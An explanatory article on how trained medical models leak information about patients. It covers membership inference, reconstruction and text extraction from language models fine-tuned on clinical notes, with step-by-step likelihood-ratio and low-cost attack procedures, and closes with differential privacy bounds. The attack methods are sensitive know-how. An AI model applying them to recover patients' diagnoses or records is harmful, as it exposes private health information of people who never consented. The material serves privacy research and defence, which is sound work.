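# Differential privacy and distillation as ways to release models trained on medical records

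## What a trained model can reveal about the people in its data

Researchers use hospitals' radiographs, electrocardiograms, laboratory results and discharge notes to train machine-learning models that read scans or predict how patients will fare. The owners of such a model usually want to release it to other hospitals or to the public. They don't release the records, but the trained model retains traces of them, which an outsider can sometimes use to work out whose records it was trained on, and occasionally what those records contained.

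Differential privacy and knowledge distillation are two frequently discussed protections. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how far any one record can change the released model. Knowledge distillation means training a second model to imitate the first and releasing only the imitation. Differential privacy comes with a proof but tends to reduce accuracy. People often propose distillation as a substitute because it seems to reduce accuracy less. Whether it can replace differential privacy depends on what leaks from an unprotected model, and how.

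A "record" here means one item of training data, such as a radiograph or a discharge note, so one patient may contribute several.

### How training leaves a mark

A diagnostic model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input such as a chest radiograph and outputs probabilities, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so the loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99.

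Training minimises a model's average loss on the records at hand, as the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) explains. Ideally, it would minimise the loss on all future patients, but nobody has their data. Training proceeds in many small steps, each of which computes the change in the weights that would lower the loss on a handful of records and moves the weights slightly that way.

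Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model more confident in the correct answer for each training record. Much of what the model learns this way is general, such as what pneumonia looks like, and helps on new patients too. Some of it is specific to the training records, so the model tends to be slightly more confident on those records than on records it wasn't trained on.

A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that overfitting is enough to let an attacker tell training records from others, and that in some cases the attacker's advantage is directly proportional to the amount of overfitting. They also proved that such attacks can work on a model that doesn't overfit, though they used a rather artificial case in which someone tampers with the training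 algorithm so that the model generalises well but still reveals which records it was trained on.

So why not just train more carefully? That helps, but there is an argument that it can't finish the job. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from data with a long tail, meaning a few common kinds of case and a great many rare ones. Feldman measures memorisation as a difference between two probabilities:

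memorisation of a record = P(correct on it, trained with it) − P(correct on it, trained without it)

Suppose only one patient in the training data has an unusual presentation of a disease. Fitting that record improves accuracy if similar patients appear later, but gains nothing if the case is a one-off. A single example can't show which is true, so near-optimal accuracy requires fitting both kinds. In Feldman's numerical example of 50,000 samples from a standard long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that fits the data poorly is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text support this theory, but that it is unclear how far it applies to typical datasets. The theory seems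 well suited to medicine because some diseases are rare.

### What an attacker can get at

An owner can release a model in two ways. They can keep it on a server and let users submit a record and get probabilities back, which security researchers call black-box access. Or they can publish the weights, which lets anyone run the model on their own computer as often as they like and inspect its internals. Researchers call this white-box access.

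The most studied attack is membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026), attackers gain only marginally from having the published weights instead of a plain prediction interface, because the model's loss on the record is already the strongest single clue.

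A reconstruction attack goes further and tries to recover the content of a training record from the model, or from the updates that hospitals exchange while training it. Access to the model's weights helps the attacker considerably. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) points out that for logistic regression, the simple weighted-sum model behind many clinical risk scores, reconstruction can come down to solving an equation. Researchers have also recovered portions of training data from the weights of neural networks alone, but *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) shows that the search behind one such attack has other solutions that fit as well as the real data. An attacker with no prior idea of what the records look like has little way of knowing which solution is real.

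The privacy concern with language models is extraction, in which a prompted model produces text from its training data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Its outputs reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

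Some text is predictable, so a match with the training text doesn't prove memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore require a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. They tested one language model on ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it reproduced endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside. The Yale experiment has a broadly similar baseline, the model before fine-tuning. When prompted with 500 tokens of a patient's record, the model reproduced 7% of 30-token stretches before fine-tuning and 28% afterwards. Clinical prose is formulaic, which accounts for some of the matches but not most of them.

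### When membership is a diagnosis

Membership inference sounds like the mildest of these attacks. The attacker already holds the record, so what is left to learn?

The harm from discovering that a person's records were used to train a model depends on who else is in the training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so anyone who has a person's blood results and establishes that they were in that data learns the diagnosis, even though the results themselves may not obviously indicate cancer. For a model trained on a general population, the same discovery may be harmless.

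Membership inference concerns only the extra risk that people run by letting their records into the training data. It excludes what any useful model unavoidably reveals about people in general. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, imagine a model that uncovers a link between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone can then infer something about people with that trait, including people whose data the model's makers never used.

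The need for prior knowledge limits the attack. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not a privacy risk in itself, especially with de-identified data, and that evaluations should measure how little an attacker needs to know for the attack to work. That seems right, and by that measure the blood-test case is the worrying one, because many people and institutions can see the results of a routine blood test.

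### The likelihood-ratio test

Shokri and colleagues carried out the first membership attacks on machine-learning classifiers. They trained "shadow models", imitations of the target whose training data the attacker knows, and used these to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. The attack was more than 70% accurate against a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records.

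The modern version is a statistical test. A high confidence on its own proves little: a model may be 99% sure about a textbook pneumonia from outside its training data and 60% sure about a strange one from inside. The useful comparison is between this model's confidence on this record and what models trained with and without the record would show. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned that into a procedure:

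1. Train many models (256 in most of their experiments) on data like the target's, half of them with the record and half without.
2. Note each model's confidence p in the correct answer and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the "with" models and one to the "without" models.
4. Query the target model with the record, and divide the height of the "with" curve at the observed value by the height of the "without" curve.

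A large ratio suggests membership. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test identifies more members at the same false-alarm rate than one based on the likelihood ratio. The attack uses estimated curves, so it only approximates the optimal test.

Some invented numbers show how much the result depends on the record. Suppose the target model is 98% confident on both an unusual patient and a typical one, which is 3.9 on the converted scale, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1. For the unusual patient, models trained with the record average 3.5 and models trained without it average 0.5, so the ratio is about 290. For the typical patient, the averages are 3.6 and 3.4, because many similar records have the same effect on the model. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the attacker learns almost nothing.

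Training hundreds of reference models takes a lot of computation, and for a while that looked like a practical barrier. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) reduced the number to one or two. Its test measures the target model's confidence on a record relative to that of the reference models, and does the same for other records from the same population. It flags the record if its relative confidence is clearly higher than that of most of the others.

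### Scoring an attack, and whom the score leaves out

An attack gives each record a score, and the attacker labels records above a chosen threshold as members of the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that do. The attack AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

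Carlini and colleagues object to AUC because it averages over thresholds that no sensible attacker would use. They recommend measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. On a standard image model, a crude attack that flags every record with a low loss was right about 60% of the time but found essentially no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The likelihood-ratio test found 8.4% of members at the same false positive rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links the low-rate measure to the "reasonably likely" standard for singling people out under European data-protection law.

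Suppose a hospital's training data contains one record for each of 10,000 patients. The attack always identifies 10 of these patients and does no better than chance on the rest.

| Patients in the training data | Number | Chance of scoring above a random non-member | Contribution to pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully exposed | 10 | 1.0 | 0.001 × 1.0 = 0.0010 |
| Indistinguishable from outsiders | 9,990 | 0.5 | 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995 |
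| All | 10,000 | | 0.5005 |

An auditor who reports an AUC of 0.50 would conclude that the model is safe, even though the attack exposes 10 patients. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% is a stricter measure, but it barely rises either. The attack catches the 10 exposed patients and about 10 others by luck, which together are 0.2% of the patients in the training data, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

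Both figures are aggregate attack success, pooled over all records. The alternative is patient-level attack success: train many models, each on a random selection of patients, and check for each patient how well the attack separates the models that included them from the models that did not. Knolle and colleagues, who used this method in an audit of medical models, compute it for each record from the same bell curves as before:

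AUC for one record = Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²) )

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the converted confidence in models trained with the record, m₀ and s₀ are the same for models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The unusual patient above scores 0.98 and the typical one 0.56. If a patient has several records, their score is the highest among those records, since identifying one is enough.

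According to Jebreel and Sánchez, a real attacker would have less success than the headline figures suggest. They found the likelihood-ratio test much weaker against models trained with standard precautions against overfitting, and weaker still when training started from a model pretrained on other data. The set of records the test flagged also changed a lot from one training run to the next, although the ranking of records was steadier.

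The share of an attacker's accusations that are correct also depends on the base rate, the proportion of candidates who are members. With the 8.4% true-positive rate and 0.1% false-positive rate above, Bayes' rule gives 99% correct accusations if half of all candidates are members, but 46% if one in a hundred is. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) goes further and argues that an inference threatens privacy only if it is unequivocal, which membership inferences rarely are.

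This is a good reason to distrust claims that anyone can attack any model. It is less reassuring for a hospital, which is responsible for even its most exposed patient. An attacker who knows that someone was treated at that hospital in the relevant years also starts with much better odds than one in a hundred that the person's record is in the training data.

### Removing names, and keeping data at each hospital

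Neither of these common precautions stops an attack on the finished model. Membership inference doesn't use the names in the training data, because the attacker already has a known person's record and tests whether the model was trained on it. Removing names from free text is also difficult. When Li and colleagues checked 200 of their model's outputs by hand, they found 30 identifiers that an automatic detection tool had missed.

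In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own data and shares only model updates, so no record leaves the hospital. The finished model still fits those records just as closely, and Knolle and colleagues conclude that federated learning offers no protection against this kind of attack. The updates can also leak data. *NL-SME* (2025) tests six methods for reconstructing images, including small medical images, from the updates alone.

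### Knowledge distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced distillation under that name to shrink large models, not to protect privacy. The developer first trains a teacher model on the original data, then runs it on a set of inputs called the transfer set, which may be fresh unlabelled data or the original training data. For each input, the developer keeps the teacher's full list of probabilities, called a soft label, rather than a single answer. The list is often smoothed with a setting called temperature so that small probabilities count for more. A student model is then trained to reproduce the soft labels. If the transfer set contains none of the teacher's records, the student never sees them, and Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, identify this as the intuition behind using distillation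 for privacy. But soft labels can convey a lot about data the student never sees. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from a transfer set of digits, so the student trained on no 3s. After they corrected one number in the student, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

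## How exposed individual patients are in unprotected medical models

The invented hospital of 10,000 patients had a pooled score of 0.50, even though an attacker could always identify ten of them. Knolle and colleagues looked for such patients in real clinical data. Their audit, published in *Nature* in June 2026, mainly covers models trained without differential privacy. The first author, Moritz Knolle, told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted that protection (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*).

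### Two hundred models for each dataset

The audit covers seven datasets. The last column of the table gives the models' diagnostic AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it.

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest radiographs | 224,313 | 64,539 | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest radiographs | 377,110 | 65,379 | 0.851 |
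| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | 0.936 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin images | 16,523 | Unknown | 0.872 |
| FairVision | Retinal images | 28,542 | 28,542 | 0.817 |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 | 0.916 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 | 0.815 |

For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 small neural networks of about 1.5 million weights, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of 100 models. They applied the likelihood-ratio test to each record and assigned each patient the highest score from that patient's records. They also took standard precautions against overfitting, such as keeping the version of each model that did best on new data, so careless training doesn't explain the results.

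Early experiments split the data by record rather than by patient, which understated the risk to patients with several similar records. A model that wasn't trained on one of a patient's radiographs may still have been trained on another that looks almost the same.

Every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, and the attack was almost perfect for some of them. This exposure was hidden when results were pooled over all records, because the attack then did little better than guessing overall. It also didn't show up in the pooled true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 1 in 10,000.

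Chance is unlikely to explain the highest scores. With 100 models trained with a record and 100 trained without it, the standard error for a record that the attack can't distinguish is about 0.04. Among 400,000 such records, chance alone would push the highest score to roughly 0.7, far below 0.95. Chance does inflate the middling patient scores. The women in EMBED average 18 or 19 mammograms each, and the highest of that many independent chance scores would be about 0.57 instead of 0.5.

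The patient score is still somewhat idealised because it is the score of the patient's most exposed record. An attacker who holds a different scan of the same person will usually do worse.

### An attack on two public models

To see what an attacker with few resources could do, Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest radiograph models from the open-source library TorchXRayVision, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used the test of Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri with a single reference model. They didn't have to train the reference model because the same library offers one trained on PadChest, a third radiograph dataset. The attack runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

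The test used 25,000 records each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each model, records from the dataset it was trained on counted as members, and records from the other dataset counted as non-members. The pooled AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

These figures are hard to interpret because the members and non-members came from different hospitals. A model may be more confident on images from its own hospital whether or not it was trained on them, and that alone would raise the AUC. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this shift and say the figures aren't directly comparable with standard evaluations, but they argue that a real attacker would face the same kind of shift. That is true of an attacker who doesn't know where a scan was taken. The experiment doesn't measure how well an attacker who knows that a scan came from Stanford, the source of CheXpert,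 could tell whether the patient was in the training data.

### Larger models and sharper images

Knolle and colleagues also trained larger models on the skin images and counted the patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more. Fitzpatrick 17k has no patient identifiers, so they treated each image as a separate patient.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share of patients with AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
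| WRN-28-2, a small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 0 |
| WRN-40-4, a larger one | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The model exposed about 1,650 images, or one in ten, and was also much better at diagnosis than the convolutional networks. This fits Feldman's argument that near-optimal accuracy requires memorising rare cases.

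It is less clear that size itself is the cause. Pretraining changed too, since the last model started from weights learned on more than 14 million natural images. But pretraining alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because Jebreel and Sánchez found that it weakens the likelihood-ratio test. The biggest jump, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, came between two versions of the same architecture that differed in image size. All the models also used training settings chosen for the small network, which may have been a poor fit for the large ones.

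The trend was similar on the much larger CheXpert dataset, although attack success was generally lower. The vision transformers were also less accurate at diagnosis there than the convolutional networks, so a hospital that chose one would have exposed its patients more and had a less accurate model.

### Who the exposed patients are

Knolle and colleagues then compared the 1% of records with the highest scores in a dataset with the dataset as a whole. In the emergency department data, records of Black patients were 31% more common in this top group than in the full dataset. Records of patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common, and those of patients with cancer were 18% more common. Even so, only about 2.3% of the Medicaid records were in the most exposed 1%.

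The result was more extreme for mammograms. Images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared in the top 1% about 13 times as often as expected, although the models were trained only to predict breast density, without tumour labels. Images of extremely dense breasts appeared there eight to nine times as often as expected.

Rarity probably explains part of this. Most groups with a large excess made up less than 20% of their dataset, but across all comparisons a group's size correlated only weakly to moderately with its excess. Confounding is also possible. Knolle and colleagues warn that breast density probably distorts their comparison of racial groups in the mammograms.

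### What an attacker needs

In the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georg Kaissis, one of the audit's senior authors, says that an attacker needs access to the model, the record in question, and models of their own trained on similar data. A publicly released model meets the first condition, and the PadChest experiment suggests that the third can be easy to meet. The record is harder to get, though Kaissis gives a cyberattack as an example of how someone might obtain it.

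A person who has stolen a hospital record usually knows the diagnosis already. In the university article's hypothetical case, an insurer raises a cancer survivor's premium after learning that their data trained a tumour-analysis model. Whoever ran that attack would have needed one of the patient's scans from the training data, and the scan would probably have shown the tumour. The immunotherapy model that works from routine blood tests is a better example of the risk, because membership in its training data could reveal a diagnosis that isn't apparent from the blood tests.

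None of the seven datasets is quite like that. Membership of MIMIC-IV-ED shows that someone visited a particular emergency department, which the stolen record would show anyway. The audit shows that some patients can be identified almost perfectly, but mostly in data where identification would disclose little.

The attack is more plausible if it requires only part of a patient's record. The emergency department models use 64 pieces of information about each visit. Knolle and colleagues kept only 20 that an outsider might realistically learn, including age, sex, vital signs and the complaint that brought the patient in. For the electrocardiograms, they kept only one of the twelve leads, or short snippets of the recording. Attack success generally fell, but some patients kept high scores in both settings. A relative or employer could know much of the reduced emergency record, though probably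 not the exact blood pressure.

Knolle and colleagues studied only membership inference against diagnostic classifiers, and they leave open whether the same patients are more exposed to other attacks. They also left out attackers who can see the weights, whom they consider a larger threat but not a realistic one where a model is deployed carefully. That reasoning doesn't apply when the owner publishes the weights.

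The objections to this kind of research considered here predate the audit and don't answer it. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that only an unequivocal inference threatens privacy. By that standard, most patients in the audit are safe, but the inference comes close to meeting it for those with scores near 1. A commentary on medical foundation models, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, warns that stressing the risks without a framework for managing them could breed "reflexive distrust" of useful technology. This is a reasonable concern about publicity, but it has no bearing on whether patients are exposed.

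### Models that generate records and notes

A generative model can output a medical history, whereas a diagnostic classifier outputs a few probabilities. An attacker may therefore be able to learn a diagnosis directly from a generative model instead of inferring it from the patient's presence in the training data.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* tested EHRMamba2, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks). It was trained on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, and it continues a patient's sequence when given the beginning as a prompt. The researchers removed any code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis from the prompt and checked whether the model produced that diagnosis anyway.

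| Sensitive diagnosis | AUC from demographics alone | AUC from the first 50 codes | Patients flagged from 50 codes | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% |

A flag means the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations sampled for that patient. Demographics alone produced no flags.

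A correct prediction may come from medical knowledge rather than memory of a patient's record. One prompt contained a very low count of CD8 immune cells, from which the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was soon discharged from the emergency department, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. To test for memorization, the researchers changed the patient's age and looked for a sudden change in the prediction. In the alcohol case, the prediction stayed similar at nearby ages and fell for older patients, which looks more like a general pattern than memory of one person.

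Their other tests gave mostly reassuring results. When the model reproduced a patient's record closely, the matching parts were common laboratory codes, mostly with normal values. Classifiers trained to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal representations did no better than chance. A membership test on 10,000 patients, using 1,024 tokens from each, found no significant difference between members and non-members. However, this test was simpler than the likelihood ratio and its result was pooled, and Knolle and colleagues' audit shows that a pooled result can reveal little about the most exposed patients. The researchers also looked separately at rare codes and found two that led the model to a sensitive diagnosis with high probability, but these codes, for dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, are themselves almost equivalent to the diagnosis.

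In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on 378,035 free-text notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in the United States. The notes still contained names, and every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV.

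The Yale experiment in the previous section gave the model 500 tokens of a patient's record, which few attackers would have. Ronaghi and colleagues started by prompting the model with only what an acquaintance might know, then added information step by step. For each diagnosis, they compared patients in the training data with patients outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. Equal performance on both groups would mean that the model is inferring the diagnosis from the prompt, while any advantage on the training patients would come from memorization.

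| What the attacker knows | Mean AUC for recovering the diagnosis | Advantage on training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

With only the information in the last row, which would fit on an appointment reminder, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The HIV figure was 0.32 higher for training patients than for patients outside the training data, for whom the model was at roughly chance level. About 96% of the generated notes contained at least one stretch of 30 tokens copied from the patient's own notes. The copied text came from 2.8 different notes on average, so information about one appointment was enough to bring out text from other visits.

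Much of the memorised text was harmless. Ronaghi and colleagues classed 36% of the memorised tokens as template, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient doesn't have, and about 87.5% in the part of the note that reviews symptoms by body system. Of the memorised passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes. Counting memorised text therefore overstates the harm. But doctors copy text from one note to the next, and repetition makes a language model more likely to memorise it. Of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes.

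The diagnosis figures have some weaknesses too. Ronaghi and colleagues computed them only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis at all. For abortion and HIV, that was about a third of outputs on average across the prompts. When the model disclosed HIV from the appointment details, it was always right, but nearly half the people tested had HIV, compared with about 1% of the training patients. Such disclosures would be less reliable in a more typical group. The model also had no later training as a chatbot. That training might have suppressed the copying or made the model more likely to answer questions about patients.

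Removing names and dates before training would probably weaken this attack, since the prompt depends on them, but Ronaghi and colleagues didn't test that. They present their results as evidence that serious leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

### Harm without an attacker

All of these risks require someone who wants to learn a patient's private information, but *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes a harm that requires only that the patient return for care.

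Suppose a model was trained on three electrocardiograms from a patient with a normal heart rhythm. Years later, the patient has a heart attack. The new recording resembles the old ones in ways peculiar to that patient, and the model associates those features with a healthy heart. It may give the heart attack a lower probability than an otherwise identical model trained without the patient's recordings.

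Knolle and colleagues divided patients' records into earlier and later ones in four datasets of electrocardiograms, chest radiographs and emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For each later record, they tested whether models trained on that patient's earlier records gave different predictions from the other models. In every dataset, the predictions differed significantly for some later records. When they divided the models at random instead, they found no significant differences.

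The average change was small, but it exceeded 70 percentage points for some records. The effect generally weakened with time. However, in a collection of electrocardiograms from 1.8 million patients, it was still detectable in some recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

The type of model made a large difference on the emergency records. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is common in clinical prediction, gave significantly different predictions on 2.25% of later records, compared with 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression. The forest and the neural network both had a diagnostic AUC of 0.834, so choosing the network would have avoided most of the bias with almost no loss of accuracy.

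Models trained on a patient's earlier records were significantly less likely to detect a new condition when that patient returned, but more accurate than they should have been when the patient's health was unchanged. A hospital that tests a model on returning patients could therefore overestimate its performance, because most of them come back with unchanged health.

It is unknown how many correct diagnoses would be lost this way. Knolle and colleagues call the number in their simulation modest, and they measured the effect on accuracy only in records where they had already detected a change. They also chose the dividing point between earlier and later records so that new conditions would be unusually frequent. The simulation did not include a doctor who could overrule the model.

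It is common for a medical model to be used on people whose records may have trained it. Germany's breast screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens, and the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system's training data to reflect the setting where the system will be used. A hospital could avoid the bias by not using the model on people in the training data, but de-identification makes it hard to know who they are. A list of those people would solve that problem, but it would also reveal whose records were used, which is what a membership inference attack tries to find out.

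## What differential privacy promises and what it does not

Knolle and colleagues measured the success of known attacks on finished models. A model that resists those attacks could still be vulnerable to a better one. Differential privacy instead restricts the training algorithm, which limits how well any attack can work, including attacks not yet invented.

### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of a 2006 conference paper, give the original form, which uses one number, ε. Researchers usually train neural networks under a looser form with a second number, δ, which comes from Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

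P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

- M is the whole training procedure, including its random choices. Its output is the trained model.
- D and D′ could be a hospital's radiographs with and without one particular radiograph. Either may be the larger dataset, so the inequality holds in both directions.
- S is any collection of models, such as all those that give this radiograph a pneumonia probability above 98%.
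- ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, including the record can make an outcome at most 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make it at most 2.7 times as likely.
- δ is a small extra allowance. With δ = 0, the guarantee is "pure" differential privacy.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices, not from assumptions about patients. Training twice on the same data gives two different models, and the definition compares the distribution of models that D could produce with the distribution for D′. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can establish it by inspecting a finished model. An algorithm without randomness can satisfy the definition only if it ignores its data.

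Social scientists used a simple version of this idea decades earlier to ask people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each person answers truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and lies otherwise. A single answer then proves little about the person who gave it, but the researcher knows how often people lie and can correct the overall percentage. If a trusted hospital holds the true answers, it can publish a much more accurate count by adding random noise only to the total. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so noise of typical size 1/ε is enough, however many patients the hospital has.

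δ exists mainly because it permits noise that follows a bell curve. Bell-curve noise stays closer to zero than the noise that pure differential privacy needs, so the results are somewhat more accurate. But far out in the tails of the curve, the ratio between the two probabilities exceeds any fixed limit. δ covers those rare outcomes.

Taken literally, though, the definition also permits an algorithm that publishes each patient's complete record with probability δ and otherwise outputs nothing, even with ε = 0. With 10,000 patients and δ = 1/10,000, it would publish one record on average. Dwork and colleagues reject this "lottery" philosophy. To make such disclosures unlikely, δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Standard methods of adding noise don't fail in this way, but ε and δ alone don't rule it out.

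### What an attacker can gain

Suppose an attacker examines the released model and declares whether a certain record was in the training data. Let S be all the models that would make the attacker say yes. If D contains the record and D′ doesn't, the probability on the left of the definition is the attacker's true positive rate for that record, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. So

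true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

By Bayes' rule, this limits how confident the attacker can become that the record was in the data. When δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε, so an attacker who starts at even odds can reach a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The highest possible attack AUC is also e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The inequality applies to "no" verdicts as well as "yes" verdicts, which gives a second limit on the true positive rate. The two limits, plotted against the false positive rate, are straight lines that meet where the false positive rate is 1 / (1 + e^ε) and the true positive rate is e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The area beneath both lines is e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

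| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest certainty from a 50% start, and highest attack AUC | Highest certainty from a 1% start | Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 60% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who was 1% sure that a patient's record was in the data can't become more than 2.7% sure. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may be much weaker than it allows.

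These limits apply to each record, however unusual, whereas a pooled attack score can be low even when a few patients are exposed. In the invented example of the likelihood-ratio test, the unusual patient produced a ratio of about 290. Pure differential privacy would limit that ratio to 2.7 at ε = 1, and would allow a ratio of 290 only if ε were at least 5.7.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can memorise any one record. On Feldman's measure, memorisation can be as high as 1 in an unprotected model, but it can't exceed 0.46 at ε = 1. If Feldman is right that near-optimal accuracy requires memorising rare cases, a strong guarantee must reduce accuracy on those cases.

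The limits also hold whatever the attacker knows and however much computing power they have. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, consider an attacker who has every training record except one and knows exactly how the training algorithm works. A hospital is unlikely to face anyone so well informed, but a limit on this attacker also applies to all weaker ones, so the hospital doesn't have to guess what outsiders know now or may learn from a future data breach.

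Membership is the natural thing to measure because the definition compares a dataset with and without a record. Kulynych and colleagues show that the guarantee limits other attacks too, including attempts to infer a missing attribute or reconstruct a whole record:

chance of success with the model ≤ e^ε × chance of success without it + δ

Suppose a note contains a random six-digit patient number, which an outsider has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing. If the model was trained with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, that chance rises to at most 2.7 in a million. The limit is much weaker for easily guessed facts. If an outsider could already guess a patient's blood group 40% of the time, a limit of 2.7 times that chance gives the patient little protection. A tighter version of the formula limits the chance to 78%.

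### Repeated releases

Hospitals usually release more than one model because they retrain as new patients arrive, and several hospitals may hold records of the same person. Many older approaches to privacy fail in this setting, because two releases that are each harmless can reveal a great deal when someone combines them.

Under the composition rule of differential privacy, the ε and δ for several releases together are at most the sums of their individual values. To see why when δ = 0, suppose an algorithm with parameter ε₁ and another with parameter ε₂ use the same data and independent random choices. The probability of any pair of outputs is the product of their two probabilities. Removing one record changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The rule still holds if someone chooses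 the second algorithm after seeing the result of the first. *Our Data, Ourselves*, by Dwork and colleagues, proves the version with δ, in which T releases that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (Tε, Tδ)-differentially private.

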